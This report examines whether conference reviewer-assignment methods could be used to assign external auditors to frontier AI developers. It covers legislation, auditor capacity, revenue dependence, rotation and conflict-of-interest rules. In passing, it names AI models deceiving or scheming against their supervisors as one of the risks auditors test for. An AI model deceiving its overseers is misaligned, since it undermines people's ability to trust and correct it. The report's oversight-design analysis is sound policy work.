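# Assigning external auditors to frontier AI developers with the methods of reviewer matching

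## How papers get reviewers, and how AI developers get auditors

In reviewer assignment, the organisers of an academic conference decide which experts will read which submitted papers. One person can do this by hand in an afternoon for a small workshop. The largest computer science conferences now receive more than twenty thousand papers a year, and their organisers leave most of the work to software that uses methods researchers have been developing since the early 1990s.

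External auditing of artificial intelligence is much newer. A frontier developer ("developer" for short) is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers let outside organisations test their models or look into their safety practices and write up what they find. These organisations go by several names, and many prefer "evaluator", but this report calls them all auditors. An audit is one defined piece of an auditor's work on one developer, with a scope, a period and a report.

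AI developers mostly choose their own auditors, but a third party could assign them instead. Its task would be much like that of conference organisers. Both have to match work that needs expert judgement with experts who have limited time, and avoid assigning experts to work where they have financial ties or friendships. How well the conference methods would work for audits depends on the details of both practices, and the assigning body so far exists only as a design.

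### The reviewer assignment problem

A conference starts with a list of papers and a list of reviewers. For each pair of paper and reviewer, software computes a fit score (called a similarity score in the research literature), a number for how well the reviewer suits the paper. The score is usually based on the reviewer's own publications and on what the reviewer has asked to read. The organisers forbid some pairs because of a conflict of interest, for example when the reviewer wrote the paper or shares a department with someone who did. The remaining pairs are eligible. Each paper needs a fixed number of reviews, commonly three or more, and each reviewer has a load cap, the most papers they may receive, often around six. The task is to choose eligible pairs so that every paper gets its reviews, no reviewer exceeds the cap, and the total fit score is as high as possible.

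The caps make assignment hard. Without them, every paper could have its best reviewers. But the best reviewer for one paper on protein folding is probably also the best reviewer for thirty others, and she can take six. If the software goes through the papers in order and assigns her to the first six that match her expertise, a later paper may get no competent reviewer, even though a small swap among the earlier assignments would have given every paper decent reviewers. So the software has to assign reviewers to all the papers at once.

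A program chair, the academic who runs the reviewing, is responsible for the assignments the software produces. The chair recruits the reviewers, sets the caps, defines what counts as a conflict, and can overrule the software on any single pair. Authors do not pick their reviewers and normally never learn who they were. Reviewers do the work unpaid, as a professional duty, and many have papers of their own under review at the same time. Researchers who study reviewer matching take these arrangements for granted and concentrate on the optimisation, but much of what is peculiar about auditing has to do with the chair's position, and little with the mathematics.

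Susan Dumais and Jakob Nielsen made an early attempt to automate the process in *Automating the Assignment of Submitted Manuscripts to Reviewers* (1992). They took the 117 manuscripts submitted to a 1991 conference on hypertext and had fifteen reviewers rate how well every abstract matched their interests. They then tested several automatic methods against those ratings, including latent semantic indexing, which can match texts that share few words if their words tend to appear in similar contexts. The automatic assignments were fairly good, but somewhat worse than those made by human experts. Dumais and Nielsen did better than the experts only by sending reviewers more papers than they had to review and letting them choose part of their load. The study measured success by the reviewers' own ratings of what suited them, which are a reasonable stand-in for expertise but do not show whether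 the reviews were any good.

Later work improved the two halves of the method separately. Camillo Taylor's *On the Optimal Assignment of Conference Papers to Reviewers* (2008) expressed the choice of pairs as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it is very large. Laurent Charlin and Richard Zemel's *The Toronto Paper Matching System* (2013) described software that scores reviewers by comparing the text of their past papers with each submission. Conference platforms now routinely offer both. The scale is also much larger than it was at the hypertext conference. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had about 21,600 submissions to its main track in 2025 and about 20,500 reviewers, according to its organisers, which makes more than 440 million possible pairs.

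### What auditors of frontier AI do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of auditors' work. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. This is partly an aspiration, since most outside assessments today, according to the paper, rely on public information and on products that anybody can use.

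An auditor may test a model, before or after release, by giving it tasks to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it will deceive the people supervising it. An auditor may also examine the company, checking who could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), whether staff follow the published safety rules, and who decides on a release and on what evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because, they argue, a model can do harm without ever reaching an outside customer.

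They also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the low end, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the top, the auditor could rule out any material deception by the developer. They judge that the best current practice reaches level one, that level two is a near-term goal for the leading companies, and that levels three and four are not yet feasible. These differences make "an audit of OpenAI" too loose a description for matching auditors to audits. A team that is very good at testing a model's hacking skills may have little idea how to examine a board's decision-making.

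Few organisations do this work, and they differ considerably. METR, a nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive or scheme against the people in charge of them. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, test models under agreements with the developers. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of outside evaluators and is not itself an auditor. Firms in related industries are also taking an interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. These contributors know the business from the inside, and several of their employers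 stand to gain if it grows.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant access to non-public material typically do so through bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Standards for these arrangements are at an early stage. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. The equivalent at a conference would be an author picking the reviewer, telling her which sections to read and having a say in whether the review appears, with no chair involved. Because the contracts are private, outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer chose an auditor for its expertise, its availability or its leniency.

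The most recent federal initiative in the United States keeps this arrangement and sets a deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House that by 31 December 2026 they will hire an external auditor and form internal teams to monitor model safety. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House published the deadlines on 3 December, giving all six companies the same four weeks. A program chair who received six requests at once for a small group of specialists would consider them together. Here each company approaches auditors separately, and if two want the same one, the outcome presumably depends on which company asked first or offered better terms.

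### Who selects and who pays under the new laws

Statutes and bills have begun to require audits, and they differ in how much say they give the developer in choosing the auditor. Selecting the auditor and paying them are separate matters, though people often confuse the two. At a conference, the chair selects the reviewers, who are unpaid.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 and became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) sets out how they would work, though only the enacted wording binds developers. This Senate draft of 19 May replaced the bill's whole text and named it the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It applies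 to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each such company must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, so the developer chooses its own auditor.

The developer may also pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result and neither party has a financial interest in the other. The developer would still comply if a foundation or a public grant covered the cost. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the audit clause does not require a licence or establish a list of approved auditors. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether its auditor is competent enough.

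The federal FRONTIER Act, as a bipartisan group introduced it in July 2026, goes part of the way towards the kind of system a program chair runs. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill's sponsors included the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must retain a third party every year for a compliance audit. The terms are very close to those of the Illinois draft, and they likewise allow the developer to pay the auditor but ban tying that pay to the results.

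A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must do that and also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its own published framework. The IVO must judge whether that framework and the company's monitoring and governance are adequate to hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It works continuously, reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.

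According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee IVOs. Applicants would have to submit their methods and their staff's qualifications, and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Licensing would create a pool of auditors whom someone other than the developer has accepted as qualified, but the developer would still choose from that pool. The Under Secretary would therefore do only the first part of a program chair's job, which is to recruit reviewers and then assign them.

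The IVO section does not address payment or repeat the rule against fees that depend on results. A separate clause tells the Under Secretary to write regulations on conflicts of interest and the disclosure of IVOs' funding, which could presumably fill the gap. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises it for licensing competing organisations that can improve their methods under the threat of losing their licences. That kind of competition depends on customers being able to switch auditors. Developers would lose that choice if a central body assigned auditors, so anyone who wants both a competitive market and central assignment will have to explain what the auditors would compete for.

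One clause of the July bill comes a little closer to a power to assign auditors. The Under Secretary may at any time require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, for reasons that include reproducing or validating earlier findings. If that means any licensed IVO, the Under Secretary could send in a second auditor whom the developer had not chosen, much as a chair asks for another review when the first ones look doubtful. But the wording is ambiguous, because elsewhere in the same section "a licensed IVO" plainly refers to the one the developer has already retained. Under that reading, the clause only lets the government have the same auditor look again.

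The drafters also seem to have expected few IVOs to be available. The duty to retain one would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or later for a company that grows into the category. The government's own auditors would report to Congress each year on how many licensed IVOs there were and whether they could meet demand.

By December 2026 the bill had been revised and faced competing proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, which Obernolte has not formally joined; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a regime for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.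 The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Both of these bills rely on IVOs. If approval depended on an IVO's findings, who chose the IVO would matter much more than it does when the findings only go into a published report.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. This would remove the market for this part of the work and most of the worry about who pays, but some of the assignment problem would remain. An agency with a few dozen evaluators and several companies to watch would have to decide which evaluators go to which company, whether someone who used to work at a company may return as an inspector, and how much each person can cover. Hashim and colleagues think the Act is the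 strongest of the three bills but note that most of its measures would take eighteen months to come into effect.

In Europe, too, the developer chooses its auditors. Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its riskiest models. It may go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators early enough but fails to appoint any. The second exception depends largely on the company's own account of its search. A regulator could check that account against a public list of accepted auditors that recorded who was available.

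### A pool with appointments by expertise

An older proposal is closer to the conference model. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked which audits of advanced AI governments should carry out themselves and which they could leave to private firms. They studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, including those for aircraft certification, radio device approval, cyber security at nuclear plants and the accounts of public companies. For each regime, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

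Public bodies were most involved where the possible harm to outsiders was large and uncertain, where the information was sensitive, and where checking a company's claims was expensive. In aviation, they take part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective any of the regimes were. Their comparison therefore shows that regulators facing similar conditions have tended to choose aviation's arrangement, but not that it would work for AI.

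For AI, they recommend a mixture of public and private auditing. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those where the tester can see some or all of the model's inner workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could handle reviews of governance and security, and tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs. They suggest that there could be a pool of auditors, with firms appointed to audits according to their expertise. A mix of public money and industry fees would fund both public institutes and external auditors. Public appointment appeals to them because they class publicly appointed auditors as independent, and any outsider whom the developer either selects or pays as less independent.

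The parts correspond fairly well to those of a conference. The pool of auditors is the list of reviewers, a fit score is meant to measure expertise, and the public body has the program chair's role. Stein and colleagues also advise auditors to concentrate on one or two subfields. If every firm in the pool were a generalist, a rota would do nearly as well as a careful assignment. The more the firms specialise, the more it matters which one the assigning body sends. The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose, with tiers and specialty endorsements, would give that body rough labels to start from.

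An assignment depends on more than expertise. The appointing official would also need to know which firms should not audit which developers, how much work each firm could take on, and what to do when two audits required the same specialists in the same month. With six developers and perhaps a dozen auditors, one person could work that out by hand. Whether a more elaborate method is worthwhile depends first on how many audits there would be and how many teams each would require.

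## How many auditors each audit needs and how much each can take on

A program chair knows roughly how much work there will be before matching starts, because every paper needs the same number of reviews and the chair recruits enough reviewers to write them. Nobody has set the equivalent numbers for AI audits. The same six developers could need six audits a year or about eighty, depending on what counts as one audit and how many teams examine the same thing.

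### What counts as one audit

The largest sensible unit for an audit is one developer for one year, which both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit use. It suits auditing governance, since the rules for approving a release change slowly and apply across the whole company. But it is a poor unit for matching, because the auditor has to cover biology, hacking, deception, the security of the weights and the conduct of the board, and specialist organisations mostly concentrate on one or two of these. A fit score for such an audit would average the areas an auditor is good at with areas it hardly works in.

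An audit could instead cover one model release, or a single risk domain within that release, such as whether the new model helps people make biological weapons. Fit scores are informative for audits this narrow, because the evaluation group SecureBio works on biological risk and Apollo Research works on deception. Stein and colleagues divide audits into broader categories (governance, security and the model itself), but they also split the model category into benchmarks, adversarial tests and studies of wider effects on society.

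When an audit is split into small units, auditors can miss problems that no unit covers. One team may find that a model's safeguards block dangerous questions about biology, and another that they block hacking, while neither checks whether the company's own staff use a copy with the safeguards switched off. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a part as the whole.

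Their remedy is a lead auditor who brings in specialists, coordinates the work and answers for all of it, including the scope and conclusions. Under the July US House text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO may likewise subcontract parts of an assessment but remains fully responsible for the report. The subcontractor must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

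If the assigning body assigns only the lead auditors and lets them choose their specialists, three leads may all hire the same biology team. Each lead would stay within its load cap, but the biology team might have far more work than any sensible cap would allow. Two supposedly independent audits could also rely on the same specialists' tests. So the assigning body would have to assign the specialists as well, or at least count subcontracts towards the specialists' caps. Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility that a lead is a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which research on financial audits has found to improve results.

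### Releases that arrive one at a time

Conference organisers can match all papers to reviewers at once because the papers arrive together. In *Matching papers and reviewers at large conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2024) describe the system they built for the 2021 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The conference had more than 9,000 papers and nearly 10,000 reviewers, with roughly three months between submission and decision.

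Some audit work could follow a calendar like that. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance and security. But they also want reviews after particular events, including releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change daily. Developers choose their own release dates, and evaluators today rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and often only days. An assigning body therefore could not wait until it had ten requests to consider together. But if it assigned each request on arrival, it would make the mistake that reviewer-matching software is designed to avoid. For example, it could assign the best biology team to a minor release in March, leaving that team unavailable for a more dangerous one in April.

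Standing assignments would avoid most of this. Each January, the assigning body could decide which team would test each developer's releases in each domain for the rest of the year, without knowing when the releases would come. It would then solve one assignment problem a year instead of handling each request as it arrives. Two developers that share a team may release models in the same week, however, so the team needs spare capacity that will sit idle at other times. Its load cap should therefore reflect how many people it can field in its worst fortnight, rather than just the number of audits it can do in a year.

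The FRONTIER Act would make slack even more important, because it would set short deadlines for urgent work that a fully booked team would struggle to do well. An IVO that decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to file a supplemental report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

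### What a second opinion adds

The laws and bills mostly require one auditor per developer. Conferences aim for at least three reviews per paper because reviewers disagree, and NeurIPS has measured this disagreement twice.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees, formed mainly by splitting the reviewers at random. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees disagreed on 43, or 25.9%. The committees agreed on the rest, accepting 22 and rejecting 101. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

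The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair (the person who recommends a decision), without telling the committees. The two committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The 882 include 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews, which count as agreements. Without them, the disagreement rate is 26.6%. As before, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

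These rates do not apply directly to audits. Committees fill a limited number of places and judge novelty, which is partly a matter of taste. An auditor may instead have to determine whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, which is a question of fact, even if it is hard to settle. Two details from 2021 seem more relevant.

In 24 cases, two committees reviewing the same paper were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Agreement within one group therefore did not guarantee that another would agree with it. An audit firm that assigns eight people to a job instead of four has not supplied the second opinion that a separate group would.

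Reviewers could also flag papers with ethical problems for a specialist to examine. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 papers on both lists. Chance would produce an overlap of only about half a paper, but adding the second set of committees still nearly doubled the number of papers flagged, from 23 to 42. Safety testing is more like looking for a rare problem than like ranking papers. Some of the flags were probably unfounded, though, since reviewers were unsure what they were supposed to flag.

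A third or fourth opinion adds less than the second. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 review scores, correcting for reviewers who mark everything high or low. About half of the remaining variation came from reviewers' shared view of the paper, and half from each reviewer's own opinion. Averaging the scores of *k* independent reviewers divides the variation from individual opinion by *k*, so the shared view accounts for *k*/(*k* + 1) of the variation in the average, which is a half for one reviewer, two-thirds for two, three-quarters for three and four-fifths for four.

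With three reviewers on each committee, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees' average scores, but the actual correlation was 0.55. The extra opinions were apparently less independent, or less informative, than the formula assumes.

Two audit teams can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers based on how many references they listed. Two audit teams that ran the same public benchmark would likewise agree, and both would miss any problem the benchmark doesn't detect. Brundage and colleagues ask for "multiple teams with no shared dependencies" only at their highest assurance level, which nobody can reach yet. But two teams could already choose their methods separately, and much of the second team's value depends on their doing so.

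At AAAI, Leyton-Brown and colleagues first gave every paper two reviews, rejected 2,615 papers that were clearly below the acceptance threshold, and used the reviews this saved on papers closer to it. From an accidental natural experiment, they estimated that only 2.9% of the rejected papers would have been accepted after a full review. Copying this in auditing, by sending a second auditor only where the first had doubts, would be riskier because the shorter process would end in a clean report instead of a rejection. An author who is wrongly rejected can submit elsewhere, but a dangerous model that is wrongly cleared would not be examined again.

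For tests where missing a problem could be catastrophic, this suggests assigning two teams from different organisations from the start. A governance audit could begin with one team, because the company's records will still be available if a second auditor is needed.

### How much work the auditors could do

Load caps keep a conference from giving all the work to its best reviewers. In 2021, NeurIPS needed three reviews for each of its 9,122 submissions, or about 27,400 in all. It had a little over 8,000 reviewers, so each had to write between three and four on average. Caps also limit how much unpaid work each reviewer does and protect papers from a hurried reading. In the 2014 data, reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter, less confident and more generous, although Cortes and Lawrence could not tell whether this affected agreement between the committees.

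A cap also limits how many decisions one person can influence. This would matter more in auditing, where a single team with a faulty biology test could miss the same risk at all six developers.

Auditing has far fewer people to draw on than peer review, where a conference chair who runs short of reviewers can write to another thousand researchers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while CAISI, its American counterpart, had far fewer resources. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the strongest independent work comes from "a few small outfits" that rely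 on whatever access they can negotiate.

The wider industry looks much bigger. A 2024 UK government study, cited in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, with over 12,500 employees. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance, and few of the employees are likely to have tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write that large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework but have yet to build frontier expertise into that work. They write that evaluation labs have the expertise, but test models and do not usually attest to compliance. The two run an AI assurance company, so they have a stake in this gap.

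Whether a few hundred people would be enough depends heavily on the choices above. If six developers each have one governance audit and two major releases a year, and every release needs tests in three domains, that makes 6 + 36 = 42 audits a year. Assigning two teams to each release test raises the total to 78. If each audit takes four people two months, 78 audits would occupy 52 people for a year, which the field could probably manage. If each takes six people four months, they would occupy 156 people, more than twice the combined staff of METR and Apollo. The longer audits are closer to what Brundage and colleagues have in mind for level two, where auditors gather their own evidence over months. These totals also assume that auditors only do audits, but many spend much of their time inventing the tests.

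Money is less of a constraint. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level-one audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level-two audit $1 million or more. A company that meets the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold could easily pay for a second audit, but finding people to do it would be harder.

Governments could do more of the work themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. It adds that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Stein and colleagues think that public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff, as in nuclear safety. At the start of 2026, only the British institute was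 close to that size.

Better figures may come if Congress passes something like the July bill, which would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the supply of IVOs, barriers to entry, and any threats to the IVOs' independence from the AI industry. The first report would be due within a year of enactment. An assigning body would need more detailed and more frequent figures, because the number of licensed firms is a poor guide to how many biology specialists are free in April. Brundage and colleagues propose public reports on audit capacity at least every quarter, which would be more useful for planning.

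### Load caps and revenue dependence

A low cap on clients can make a paid auditor less independent, because it concentrates the auditor's income. An auditor limited to two clients who pay equal fees, and with no other work, would lose half its income if either left, and both clients would know that. A low cap on papers doesn't create this problem for peer reviewers, because they are unpaid. A reviewer is as free to reject the only paper she reads as she would be to reject one of six.

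Regulators in other fields have tried to limit this kind of revenue dependence. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual benchmarks treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for an auditor to meet either benchmark from frontier work alone. Even an auditor that worked for all six developers and charged them equal fees would get 16.7% of its income from each, and with unequal fees the largest client would supply more. An auditor would need at least seven clients to meet the 15% benchmark and at least ten to get down to 10%.

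Income from elsewhere can bring the share down. If each of *n* frontier clients supplies a fraction *t* of an auditor's total income, the remaining 1 − *nt* has to come from other sources:

| Frontier clients, paying equal fees | Share from each, with no other income | Other income needed to reach 15% | Other income needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
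| 3 | 33.3% | 55% | 70% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 10% | 40% |

An auditor with two frontier clients would therefore have to earn at least 70% of its income outside frontier auditing. Big accounting firms already do. A specialist lab would have to move most of its staff to other work, such as testing hospital software or bank chatbots, and its scarce experts would have less time for the work that only they can do. Philanthropic grants, which already support much of the field, might provide the outside income instead. But the benchmark is a share of fees, so whoever wrote the rule would have to decide whether grants count, and a lab funded mainly by one foundation would depend on that foundation.

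Subcontracting can make auditors look less dependent on a developer's money than they are. Suppose a large firm leads an audit and hires a small lab to run the tests. The developer's fee is a small share of the firm's income, but the lab may get half of its income from that job, and it will know whose model it is testing. The share of income from each developer would have to be calculated for subcontractors too, with payments traced back to the developer they came from.

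If every developer paid into a common fund and the fund paid the auditors, no developer would pay an auditor directly. Auditors would depend on the fund instead, and someone would have to set the rates and decide what work was good enough to pay for.

The simplest course is to raise the threshold, and Brundage and colleagues say frontier AI may need a higher one. A limit of 20% would admit an auditor that worked for all six developers, but an auditor with two equal clients and no other income needs a limit of 50%, which would exclude hardly anyone. A 50% limit might still be defensible under central assignment, because revenue from one client is dangerous mainly because the client can take it away. If the developer cannot dismiss the auditor and has no say in what work it gets next year, a 50% share gives the developer much less leverage. The same share deserves much more suspicion under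 the present system, where the developer chooses its auditor and can choose again.

### Changing auditors

After several years with the same staff, even an auditor with no money at stake may start accepting explanations that a newcomer would question. Rotation, a limit on how long an auditor may stay with one developer, addresses this directly. It also spreads an auditor's income across more developers over time. An auditor that has two clients at once and changes both every term will have worked for all six developers after three terms, although each client still supplies half its income in any one year.

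When auditors rotate, the new team has to learn how the company trains its models, where it keeps its records and which of its staff make decisions. If that takes four months, an auditor that stays for one year spends a third of its time learning, and one that stays for three years spends a ninth. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at level three to involve engagements of several years, partly because continuous monitoring is of little use to someone who has just arrived.

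A handover from the previous auditor would shorten the new one's learning period. AAAI tried something similar in 2021, when it let authors resubmit high-scoring papers that two other conferences had rejected and used those conferences' reviews in place of its own first round. It received 688 papers this way and accepted 268. This saved the organisers a good deal of reviewing, but it meant relying on any mistakes the earlier reviewers had made. An incoming auditor who starts from its predecessor's files would save work and take on the same risk. Those files should exist, since the July bill would require IVOs and very large developers to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for five years.

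If each audit had two teams, the assigning body could replace one at a time, so that one team always knew the company. This works even with a very small pool. Suppose only three teams in the world are qualified to test for biological risk. Each developer has two of them at a time, and every term the third team replaces the one that has been there longer. Six developers would have twelve places to fill, so each team would have to work for four developers at once. That would be impossible with a load cap of two but possible with a cap of four, and each team would draw a quarter of its audit income from each client.

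## Writing the conflict-of-interest rules

Reviewer-matching software never assigns a reviewer to a paper when there is a conflict of interest, however high the pair's fit score. A conference with twenty thousand reviewers can use a long list of conflicts, because the next-best reviewer is usually almost as good. An assigning body with eight auditors could have nobody left to audit one of the developers, even if its list were no stricter than a conference's.

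### How conferences find conflicts

Some conferences ask authors to identify most conflicts of interest themselves. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, makes authors mark "all and only" the programme committee members with whom they have a conflict. Conflicts include anyone who worked at the same company or university in the past two years, collaborators from the same period, relatives and close friends. A thesis supervisor counts for life. The word "only" bars authors from inventing a conflict to avoid a harsh critic. The organisers may reject a paper immediately if its list is incomplete or wrong.

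Conferences that use the OpenReview platform, such as NeurIPS, rely more on software. Authors and reviewers list their jobs, email addresses, publications and personal relations, such as supervisors and family members, in their profiles. OpenReview's published code includes a conflict policy written for NeurIPS. It compares the web domains of the institutions where two people have worked over a number of years that the organisers set, ignoring internships. It also looks for papers they wrote together in that period. Declared co-authors and co-workers stop counting as conflicts after the same number of years, but supervisors and relatives do not.

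Matching by web domain is crude because it flags two Google employees who have never met but misses two old friends who never shared an employer or a paper. The software also cannot find a job that somebody has left off their profile. Nobody has a good count of the conflicts that conferences miss, because chairs mostly learn of the ones that software or a complaint reveals. Some researchers hide their conflicts deliberately. In *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021), Michael Littman described groups who did this so that they could review each other's papers.

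Most large machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so a reviewer often cannot report a conflict even if she wants to. An auditor knows which company it would audit and can report its ties to that company before it is assigned. Self-declaration should therefore work better for auditors than for reviewers, if auditors are willing to report their ties.

### A list of ties for auditors

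Unlike a reviewer, an auditor is an organisation whose staff have ties of their own. Suppose an auditor has twenty employees, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of some tie to a given developer, such as old shares or a recent job. The chance that at least one has a tie is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one person's tie excluded the whole organisation, an auditor like this could not audit most developers. Most personal ties should therefore exclude only the person. The organisation should be excluded when it has a tie itself, or when an owner, a director or anyone who would lead the audit has one.

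The assigning body should collect declarations from both developers and auditors. A developer can list its shareholders, its former employees and the people it pays, and the body could compare that list with the auditors' own declarations. If a connection appears in only one side's declaration, someone has made a mistake or left something out.

A workable list might look like this. The software can still assign a pair whose score has been lowered, but only where the alternatives are clearly worse.

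| Tie | Record that would reveal it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options in the developer | Signed declarations; the developer's shareholder list | Exclude the organisation if it or the lead auditor holds them; otherwise exclude the person |
| Shares held through a fund | Declarations; the fund's published holdings | Disclose |
| Recent job at the developer | CVs; the developer's employment records | Exclude from leading the audit for a set period; disclose for narrow technical work |
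| Consulting for the developer | Contracts and invoices from both sides | Exclude from auditing anything the consultant helped to build; otherwise lower the score |
| Joint research | Publications; research agreements | Exclude from judging the joint work; otherwise lower the score |
| Free model access or computing credits | Access agreements | Disclose |
| A funder with a stake in the developer | The auditor's accounts; the developer's ownership filings | Lower the score; exclude if the auditor could not survive without that funder |
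| Ties to a rival developer | The same declarations, covering every developer | Exclude if the rival owns the auditor or the lead holds its shares; disclose ordinary audit work |
| Use of the developer's models as audit tools | The report's account of its methods; usage logs | Disclose, and check the results another way |

Direct equity is the clearest case. A lead auditor with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $200,000 if a damning report took 10% off their value. If she instead had $100,000 in a pension fund that kept 5% of its money in the company, the same fall would cost her $500. Indirect holdings can be awkward to classify. Google develops AI and owns shares in Anthropic, so shares in its parent company, Alphabet, are a direct stake in one developer and an indirect stake in another. Brundage and colleagues add that former employees of private developers may be unable to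 sell their shares at short notice. A rule against holding such shares could keep some of the best-informed people out of auditing for years.

Recent employees pose another difficulty because the job that creates their conflict of interest also gives them expertise. Someone who built a developer's monitoring system last year will know where its weak points are, and may be responsible for some of them. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, meaning a minimum wait between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order. They accept that a long wait could exclude too many people, so as a fallback they would let a recent employee do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor, under a lead auditor without that history.

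Conflict-of-interest rules can penalise the audit organisation when one of its staff moves to the developer. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a public company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI would give auditors a reason to care where their senior staff go next.

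Auditors who also consult may end up assessing their own work, such as a safety framework they helped to write. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between consulting and auditing. Large firms that enter the field will test that boundary. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. An assigning body would have to decide whether that practice may audit Anthropic, and whether it may audit OpenAI.

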